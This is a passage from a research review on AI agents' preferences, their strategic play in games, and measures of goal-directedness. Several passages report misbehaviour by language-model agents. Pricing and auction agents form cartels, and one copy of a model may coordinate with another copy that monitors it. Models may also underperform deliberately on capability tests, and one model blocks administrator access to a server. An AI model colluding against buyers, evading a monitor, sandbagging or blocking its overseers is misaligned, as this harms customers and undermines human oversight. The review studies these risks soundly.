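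Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, or put it after pages of software code, but none of these changes gives the model a different task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same kinds of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked 50 outcomes in broadly the same order across these tasks, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that valued two groups equally in one task might value one group about two and a half times as much as the other in another task.

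In a separate test on opinions about countries, such as which has the more interesting culture, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive. So a more capable model may be more consistent within one setting but less consistent across settings.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with the choices they make in detailed scenarios, and reports that a minor change in a prompt's format often changes which option a model prefers. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates how much models acting as travel agents would pay for features such as a view, and finds that these amounts depend heavily on how the prompt presents the user.

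The link between scale and coherence is also disputed. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests models on 100 "ladders" of related statements that vary in some quality. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini scored 74.3% for coherence and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. Reasoning before answering made more difference than model size.

### Does a model trade one thing for another?

If a model has a utility function, it should give up some of one good thing to get enough of another. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested this with a game in which a model picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as less computing power, more human oversight or deletion, and the penalty's severity ranged from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 brought free time. A model that dislikes a penalty should stop picking 3 once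 the penalty is severe enough.

The researchers tested 48 combinations, trying each of the six versions on eight models. As the stakes rose, the model's choices changed in a large and orderly way in only 5 combinations. The trade-off was weak in 17, and the researchers detected none in the other 26. They conclude that current models lack unified preferences.

The 26 combinations don't show that the models violated the axioms of expected utility, because the prompt told them to maximise points. A model that picks 3 regardless of the penalty is following its instructions and breaks no axiom. Claude Opus 4.1 showed odd but consistent priorities, ignoring every penalty except deletion, which it avoided at any severity above zero.

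Irregular choices are better evidence of incoherence. In 22 combinations, the choices changed without an orderly pattern, for example by moving back and forth as the penalty grew. Some of this could be noise. The researchers took 50 answers at each level of severity, and they did not classify a change as orderly if it had even one small reversal between two levels.

### Reasoning before choosing

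Buchanan and Foster, like Wasson and colleagues, tested models without step-by-step reasoning because they needed single-token answers. This may have made the models look worse than they are in ordinary use. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with reasoning on and off. Models complied more often when they reasoned first, across families and sizes. The researchers think it is a mistake to use models without reasoning in economic settings at all, because such models often fail basic requirements.

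Reasoning also changed what the models preferred. Without other instructions, models that reasoned tended to choose the option with the highest average payout. Offered $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, such a model takes the gamble, which is worth $10 on average. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Tak and colleagues studied closely, followed this rule almost exactly, but it still strongly preferred a bet with a known fifty-fifty chance to one with unknown odds. The four axioms don't cover that preference, because they deal only with known probabilities.

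The researchers then tried to induce emotions in the model. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When a prompt told it to feel angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure payment. Emotional prompts and a second method, which altered the model's internal activity, reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly. An evaluator who tracked only compliance could therefore miss a large change in the model's choices, which would matter more than a few extra inconsistencies in a system that manages someone's savings.

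### Do fitted utilities predict behaviour?

A model's answers to questions about hypothetical outcomes are a safety concern mainly if the same preferences guide its actions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether they do by offering models things they seemed to prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method on seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, replicating the original finding that one scale can fit such choices.

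Next, they told the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the prize. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%.

The models were able to produce better or worse work, and the judges were able to tell:

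| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no prize | 40.5% |

In the last row, models did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so they don't always ignore the consequences attached to a task. In three of the four subject areas, both prizes were lives saved, so a model could consider either one worth the effort. But models did no better work for a preferred outcome even when the alternative was no prize.

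Fitted preferences seem to predict some behaviours better than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, also from 2026, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but the evidence on task performance was mixed. Giving advice resembles the original questions much more than writing an essay does.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to direct questions with their play in three social dilemmas, games in which self-interested choices leave everyone worse off. When the models had no assigned persona, their answers suggested more concern for other players and the environment than their play did. A model's choices in one game helped predict its choices in another.

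When asked a direct question, a model may also give the answer the evaluator seems to want. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a tourist who asks whether to book an elephant trek or visit a sanctuary. DeepSeek's written reasoning immediately identified this as a common ethical dilemma. The same model might give less weight to the elephants if it were booking a whole holiday in which the trek was one item among many.

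### Which is worse, a coherent bias or an incoherent one?

Suppose a charity uses a model to choose between 10,000 pairs of equally needy patients, each with one patient from country A and one from country B. If the model consistently prefers people from B, every treatment goes to B. If it always picks the patient listed first, and the order is random, each country gets about half. The first model is coherent but does more harm than the second, whose arbitrary choices mostly balance out between the countries.

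The answer can change if someone is trying to exploit the system. A hospital in A that discovers how the second model chooses can get all its patients treated by listing them first. This wouldn't work on the first model, because its choices don't depend on the order.

Incoherence also makes a bias harder to find. An auditor could discover the first model's preference with a few dozen questions, and the charity could correct it or stop using the model. A model whose preference depends on the setting might treat both countries equally in the auditor's questionnaire but favour B when filling in the charity's forms. Trhlik and colleagues therefore warn that a safety guarantee from one setting provides limited assurance in another.

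The charity's model could do harm even if its preferences don't motivate it. Its only task is to pick one of two options, and Mazeika and colleagues' questions measured that kind of choice. Zhou and Ackerman's finding that preferences don't affect effort is therefore not reassuring in this case.

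## Testing strategic play against equilibrium

The hospital that gets its patients treated by listing them first is playing a game against the charity's model. When other agents can respond to a model's choices, the usual ideal is a Nash equilibrium. Whether a model should play one depends on how far the players' interests conflict.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to get, on average, at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, against any opponent. This is because the opponent's equilibrium strategy is already a best reply, so switching to another strategy can't win the opponent more or make the player lose more. There is no such guarantee in games where the players' interests partly agree, and equilibrium play in those games can leave everyone worse off than they could have been.

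### How much a perfect opponent could win

A strategy's exploitability measures how far it falls short of this guarantee. It is the amount beyond the equilibrium value that an opponent can win by playing the best reply. The fugitive who used one bridge half the time had an exploitability of one sixth.

A good record against ordinary opponents does not show that an agent has low exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent can win by exploiting the flaws of a fixed set of opponents while remaining easy to beat. But calculating an exact best reply requires searching the whole tree of possible moves, which is impossible in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained a second program to search for the best reply. The amount that program wins is a lower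 bound on the agent's true exploitability. It learned to exploit even an agent based on AlphaZero, the design behind DeepMind's champion chess and Go programs.

### Fifty new card games

Until recently, language models were poor at games like poker. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 against programs designed to approach equilibrium. Over 100 games of Limit Texas Hold'em, GPT-4o lost 167 chips and o4-mini lost 117. Some failures had little to do with strategy. For example, Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, correctly reasoned that its hand was weak and it should fold, but then raised.

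Newer models do much better, even in games they can't have seen. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a generator that produces two-player betting games with new rules. In one of them, a player can peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. The researchers selected 50 games and had 12 models play 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier matches. GPT-6 Astra came first, about three chips per game ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, which came last.

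Shadarevian and colleagues also calculated the equilibrium for 27 of the games and had ten models play against it. The five frontier models lost an average of 0.004 chips per deal, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

A player can break even against an equilibrium player and still be easy to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an equilibrium player, who chooses at random and never takes advantage of the pattern. Anyone who noticed the pattern would win every game. Testing against an equilibrium player therefore exposes moves that such a player would never make, but not predictability.

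The researchers tested whether the models were predictable by giving each one the same prompt ten times at decisions where equilibrium play requires randomising. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer at only 9% of these decisions. An opponent who knew its habits there could win about 0.02 chips per deal, compared with 0.13 against the weakest models. These losses are small, but the calculation assumes that the model plays every other move perfectly. The 23 unsolved games include most of the hardest ones, and most of the 23 are too large to solve on one machine, so nobody knows how exploitable the models are in the games where mistakes are most likely.

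Equilibrium play can also lose to a weak opponent. In one three-card game, the rules reveal who holds the queen, so the other player must have the jack or the king. At equilibrium, that player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times in thirteen. The chance that a bet is a bluff is then

(9/13) / (1 + 9/13) = 9/22 ≈ 41%

which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B. Llama called with the queen every time, so each bluff cost GPT-6 Astra six chips. Despite ranking first overall, it did worse than the average model in this game.

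A player can compromise between safety and profit. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) builds on one such method, in which the player predicts the opponent's strategy and then solves a modified game where the opponent must follow the prediction with probability *p* and can otherwise play freely. If *p* is 0, the solution is the ordinary equilibrium, and if *p* is 1, it is the best reply to the prediction. With a value in between, the player wins more from a predictable opponent while limiting the loss if the prediction is wrong.

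These results all measure ability, not alignment. The researchers told the models to maximise their chips, and the best ones were able to. The same skill would help an agent negotiate for a customer or for a fraudster. A low score is not reassuring either, because an agent that plays badly may lose its user's money.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma scored two ways

Things change when the players have something to gain together. Here are one player's points in a Prisoner's Dilemma:

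| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect and get 1 point each. If both cooperated, they would get 3 each.

Now suppose a model plays against a copy of itself, and each copy independently cooperates with probability *p*. The average payoff per round is

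3p² + 0 × p(1 − p) + 5(1 − p)p + 1(1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

A model that cooperates 98% of the time earns about 2.98 against a copy of itself, while one that cooperates 2% of the time earns about 1.06. The best reply to either model is to defect, which earns an opponent 4.92 against the first and 1.08 against the second. Subtracting the equilibrium payoff of 1 gives an exploitability of 3.92 for the cooperative model and 0.08 for the defecting one. An evaluator who ranked the models by distance from equilibrium would therefore prefer the defecting model, even though its copies earn about a third as much.

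The 3.92 is still a warning, because against an opponent who always defects, the cooperative model earns only 0.02 points per round, while the defecting model earns 0.98. In a repeated game, a model can avoid most of this loss by responding to its partner's moves. Tit for tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds it earns 30 points against itself and 9 against a constant defector, only one fewer than it would get by defecting throughout. An evaluator who tested a model only against copies of itself couldn't distinguish tit for tat from unconditional cooperation.

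Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used the same payoffs in a ten-round game. It was one of 38 games that 25 models played against each other and against fixed strategies. In competitive games, the models behaved similarly and stayed close to theoretical benchmarks. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a single round.

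Cooperation rates also changed sharply between model versions. They rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, but among OpenAI's smallest models they fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. A company that upgrades its negotiating agent could therefore end up with one that rarely cooperates.

When both players know that a game will end after round ten, neither can be punished for defecting in that round, so an ideal self-interested player defects. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine can't win cooperation in round ten, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

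Gemini's final move is the equilibrium move, but the move suggests that Gemini's earlier cooperation depended on the threat of retaliation. This is worrying in an agent that will deal with people who can't retaliate. Claude's behaviour is harder to interpret. Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward reasoning.

### Dilemmas with high stakes

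We may not learn much about how models make important decisions from their scores in abstract games. For *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore had GPT-5.1 turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 realistic scenarios, each with the structure of one of six simple games. They had each of 15 models play both sides and counted how often the two choices produced the highest total payoff.

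| Game | The difficulty | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting | 47% |
| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way, but disaster follows if neither does | 77% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to make the same choice but prefer different ones | 47% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation pays most but is risky if the other side plays safe | 57% |
| Coordination | Both need to make the same choice | 80% |
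| No Conflict | None; included as a check | 100% |

Overall, the models missed the best joint outcome 39% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of scenarios, while both copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 2%.

In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or build them quickly, while a rival country makes the same decision. Claude chose to limit them and Grok chose to build them quickly. If both countries build quickly, both end up worse off than if both had held back, but building quickly is better for the minister's own country whatever the rival does. Calling Grok's choice a failure therefore assumes that the right ideal is to maximise the two governments' combined payoff, which leaves out the people the weapons might kill.

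If the minister took advice from Claude and the rival took it from Grok, the minister's country would get its worst outcome. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the rate of best outcomes was 6 points lower on average than when models played themselves, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

The wording of the scenarios had a large effect. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories raised equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that maximised the total payoff by 10.6. When models saw only the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, without a story, they chose the equilibrium action about 91% of the time. An evaluator who used only abstract games would conclude that almost every model defects and miss the difference between Claude and Grok on the minister's question.

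Cobben and colleagues then tested six models with text added to the prompts to change the rules. Describing a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised the rate of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while describing a binding contract raised it by only 3. Contracts made outcomes worse in Chicken, which in its classic version has two drivers speeding towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The crash rate rose from 6% to 38% with contracts, and to 26% when the players exchanged messages instead. A model that has learned from a contract that the other driver will swerve does best by going straight, and when both models reason this way, they crash.

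The models were following their incentives in those cases, and the harm came from giving both sides the same reassurance. But the mediator and the contracts were only described in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how well real ones would work.

### Do reasoning models free-ride?

A public goods game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for groups. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) uses a version in which seven copies of a language model each start with 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally. If all seven are in one group, a player who contributes a token gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, although the group as a whole gains 0.6.

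Each round, the players also choose whether to join a group whose members can reward or punish each other, and they have another 20 tokens for this. Each player ends the round with 40 tokens if nobody contributes anything, which is the equilibrium, and with 52 if everybody contributes everything.

The researchers compared older models that answer directly with early "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted a player as a free-rider if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

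| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Direct | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Of the models tested, o1-mini made contributions closest to the equilibrium, but it earned slightly less than equilibrium play would have. Punishment is the likely reason, since each punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

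The finding doesn't establish that reasoning makes models selfish. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from one run each, and all of these models are now old.

Later results are mixed. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested models in a task where they lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 still withheld help and wrote about "leverage" and its "bargaining position". GPT-4.1-mini hardly ever did this, but its group still did badly because the model lacked the competence to help. Cooperation can also break down without reasoning. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning switched off cooperated in 87% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it saw no history, but in only 25% when it saw the last 80 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time in both conditions.

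*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports a result more favourable to reasoning. The reasoning models it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, adjusted more to their partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. They also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for both the individual and the group, while the models without reasoning sometimes defected.

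Reasoning probably makes models more sensitive to incentives, and whether that helps depends on the incentives. A model that ignores incentives can also look generous. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites an experiment in which models kept contributing the same amount to a public good even when it returned nothing. Those contributions benefited no one, so an evaluator should vary the payoffs before concluding that a model cares about the group.

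### Copies that coordinate without talking

A company may run thousands of copies of the same model, and those copies will often have to deal with each other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model. The copies played once, without communicating, and were told to maximise their own reward.

The scale ran from −1 for the worst joint outcome, through 0 for an equilibrium, to 1 for the best joint outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors would score 0 and two cooperators would score 1. Where a game had several equilibria, the researchers set 0 at the worst symmetric one, which makes it easier to score above 0.

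Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna also beat the equilibrium but scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game and Battle of the Sexes. The 11 smaller open models varied widely.

The models may have scored high because they followed the evidential argument for cooperating with a copy, which is that the copy will probably make the same choice. But a model that cooperates with everyone would get the same result, so the scores alone can't show that the models reasoned this way.

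Being alike hurts the copies when they need to do different things, such as searching different rooms. If both always choose the same room, they fail every time, whereas they would choose different rooms half the time if each tossed a coin. Several of the open models scored below −0.5 in these games. Most of the open models also did worse than equilibrium play in larger team games, especially when each member had three actions. The researchers didn't test the two stronger models in teams because of the cost.

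*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested pairs of models in four games and found that more similar pairs cooperated more. A cooperation score from play between copies of a model may therefore overstate how well it will cooperate with less similar models.

The ability to succeed at these games is useful when copies of a robot have to divide up a search without a radio link. But the same ability is behind Anthropic's safety worry about using one copy of a model to monitor another, so a high score for joint payoff can be a reason to choose a different model as the monitor.

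### When cooperation is a cartel

Two shops buy the same item for $4 each and sell it to the same ten customers. If both charge $7, each sells five and makes $15. If both charge $6, each makes $10. If one charges $6 and the other $7, the cheaper shop sells all ten and makes $20, and the other makes nothing. The payoffs of 20, 15, 10 and 0 have the same order as those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and charging $7 is the cooperative move.

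This cooperation is collusion. The shops' combined profit rises from $20 to $30, and the extra $10 comes from the ten customers, who each pay a dollar more. A test that counted only the players' payoffs would reward it. Adding up everyone's gains and losses would show no harm here either, because the money only moves from buyers to sellers. In practice, some customers would refuse to pay $7, so some sales that would have benefited both sides would not happen.

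Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without being told to and without communicating. When one algorithm cut its price, the others lowered theirs for a while as punishment, then gradually returned to high prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found the same kind of outcome with language models. Their pricing agents reached prices and profits above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went, and the agents seem to have kept prices up partly to avoid starting a price war.

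An agent that can communicate may collude openly. The forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which agents were told to maximise profit and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels. One agent proposed that all the sellers ask for 63 in the next round and promise not to undercut each other. Agents can also avoid competing on price at all. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which language-model firms divided a market between them without communicating.

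An evaluator who measured these agents' distance from equilibrium would have to be careful about which equilibrium to use. Charging $6 is the equilibrium if the shops compete once. But suppose they compete every week, and each will charge $6 for ever if the other undercuts it. If a shop values next week's profit at 80% of this week's, keeping the price at $7 is worth

15 + 0.8 × 15 + 0.8² × 15 + … = 15 / (1 − 0.8) = $75

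Undercutting earns $20 now and $10 a week afterwards, which is worth 20 + 0.8 × 10 / (1 − 0.8) = $60. So the high price is also an equilibrium, and colluding agents could get a perfect score for playing it. The evaluator needs to use the competitive price as the reference point because the test is meant to protect buyers.

The same calculation suggests that collusion will fail when shops are too impatient. A shop that values next week's profit at 40% of this week's gets about $26.67 from undercutting and $25 from holding the price, so it undercuts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) similarly finds, in a more general model, that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. Much of the earlier research used identical or nearly identical agents, so it may overstate how easily different agents would collude. That research would be a better guide if competing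 shops all bought their pricing agent from the same company.

### Choosing a reference point

Equilibrium is the right standard when interests are completely opposed and the opponent may be skilled. An agent that defends a computer network should assume attackers will look for patterns in its behavior, so its exploitability matters more than its record against last year's attacks. An evaluator who knows the opponents are weak may prefer to measure how much the agent wins.

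Total welfare suits an agent that acts for everyone affected, such as a system that divides water between farms. The total has to include people outside the game, because otherwise a cartel can look like a success. Scoring the minister's decision by the payoffs of two governments has the same weakness.

Most agents will act for one person or company, and in those cases the client's interest is the natural starting point. A buyer's agent that pays a car dealer $1,000 more than necessary leaves their combined payoff unchanged but fails the buyer. Serving the client can still mean cooperating, since suppliers will soon stop dealing with an agent that always defects. It can also mean refusing to cooperate with a stranger who has cheated other people. An evaluator can test for both behaviors by varying the partner and the number of rounds while keeping the client's goal fixed.

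The client's interest can't be the only standard, because a shop owner may profit from a cartel. If an evaluator scores pricing agents on profit alone, the top scorer may be one that has learned to keep every shop's price at $7. The evaluator can still score agents by the owner's profit, but only among strategies that don't involve colluding with competitors.

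## Separating lack of ability from lack of pursuit

A pricing agent that earns less than it could may be bad at pricing, or it may be making poor use of abilities it has. Its earnings can fall short of an ideal agent's by the same amount in both cases.

Suppose random prices would earn a shop $20 a day, and the best strategy without collusion would earn $100. Two agents each earn $50. On a scale from random play to the ideal, both score

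(50 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 37.5%

Separate tests of the first agent's skills, such as estimating demand, suggest that it could earn at most $60. The second agent did perfectly on those tests, so it could earn $100. Compared with what it could have earned, the first agent scores

(50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 75%

while the second still scores 37.5%.

The shop's owner can't get much more out of the first agent without making it more capable. The second agent has abilities it isn't using for the shop, perhaps because it cuts its work short or is pursuing something other than profit. An evaluator who took $50 as the limit of the second agent's ability would underestimate what it could do in pursuit of another goal.

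Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call the second kind of percentage goal-directedness:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (attainable score − random score)

The attainable score is the best average score possible with the model's measured abilities. A result of 0 means the model did no better than random play, and 1 means it made full use of its abilities, however limited they are. A result above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated those abilities.

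### Stacking blocks

The attainable score is the hardest of these numbers to find. Everitt and colleagues estimated it by splitting a task into subtasks and testing the model on each separately.

In the Information Gathering task, the model had to choose two blocks that would make the tallest possible tower. It didn't know the blocks' heights, but it could measure them as often as it liked, and each measurement was typically off by about 10%. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its error. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks it believed were tallest. The average height of the simulated towers was the attainable score.

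There were three other tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random disruptions and irrelevant text |
| Combined | Do all of this without being given the heights |

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, using three to five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and their small shortfalls on Information Gathering and the Combined task could have been due to chance.

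The most common failure was measuring too few times. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when the whole task was to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any.

Models that performed better were not always more goal-directed. GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its goal-directedness was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task, but about as many as expected from its separate results, so its goal-directedness was close to 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

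Models can become less accurate in long conversations, so the researchers also had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally still did better than on the full task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below its attainable score.

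The method assumes that models use their full abilities on the subtasks. If the second pricing agent had also cut corners in its skills tests, the evaluator might have estimated its attainable score at $60 and its goal-directedness at 75%. Deliberate underperformance on these tests would also look like inability.

A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and both goals conflict with measuring a block ten times. Stopping early may even be correct by the standard of bounded optimality if taking longer has a downside, although the prompt didn't limit the number of measurements.

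### Wrong moves on an inaccurate map

Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and examined its internals for the causes of its mistakes.

The model was given a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. On grids without walls, all its moves were optimal, but only 67% of its moves in mazes were. To find out whether the model had misread the map, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was imprecise, labelling around 70% of squares correctly and placing the goal within two squares of its true position on average.

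On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs, not a lack of pursuit, explain a substantial share of the failures.

The 58% probably overstates the case, because there are only four possible moves and more than one can be optimal, so some matches would occur by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87% against 83%), which would be odd if the reconstruction showed exactly what the model believed. The researchers attribute this to forcing the reconstruction to put the goal in a single square when the model's own representation was vaguer.

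In another test, the model seemed to pursue the wrong thing. The researchers placed a key on a grid that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

In both studies, the researchers gave the model its goal. An evaluator may also want to know whether a system is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

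Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function to test, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single choice, each option's probability is proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option.
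3. Find the value of β that best predicts what the mouse really does.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities that this prediction gave to the mouse's moves, and subtract the same figure for a coin toss.

For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, and the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

| Behaviour | Score |
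|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese half the time | 0 |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards it | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from it | 0.69 |

The last row arises because β can be negative, which makes a mouse that always avoids the cheese as predictable as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this result strange could give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than random.

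When the goal is unknown, a computer can search a family of utility functions for the one with the highest score. The result depends heavily on the choice of family. If the family includes utilities for the system's own actions, assuming that the system wants to do exactly what it does will perfectly predict any system that always acts the same way in the same situation. MacDermott and colleagues say that for this reason, scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful.

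This measure doesn't separate ability from pursuit. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not care much about cheese. Everitt, who worked on both measures, later designed the block-stacking tests to make that distinction.

### What does the mouse want?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of its examples are situations in which behaviour can't reveal a goal. In one, a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever way it goes, so a mouse that wants to reach the hole does no better than one that wanders at random. Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined here because the attainable score equals the random score, which means dividing by zero. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero when an agent can't affect the outcome, but this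 means only that there is no evidence of a goal.

Identifying the exact goal is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that would end its hunger, and all three goals would lead to the same moves in a maze with one piece of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard draw a parallel with a language model that blocks administrator access to a server. The model might be protecting itself or applying a security rule too strictly. An evaluator can test some alternatives by changing the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with bread, but other alternatives always remain.

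A second mouse makes the calculation much harder, because the work of solving the resulting game grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify which task a network had learned from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against methods like Arghal and colleagues', which recovered a goal's approximate location from a model's activity during a task.

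They argue that a goal-directedness score measures how well a chosen model of an agent fits the system, so the score depends on the choice of model as well as on the system. They prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, but accept that the measures can be useful if evaluators state their assumptions. The objection about defining the goal is weaker against the block-stacking tests, because the researchers set the goal and measured only how fully a model used its abilities to reach it.

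### Rational value risk

Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to separate a wrong objective from a failure to maximise the right one. They define rational value risk as

average utility of the ideal reasoner's answers − average utility of the model's answers

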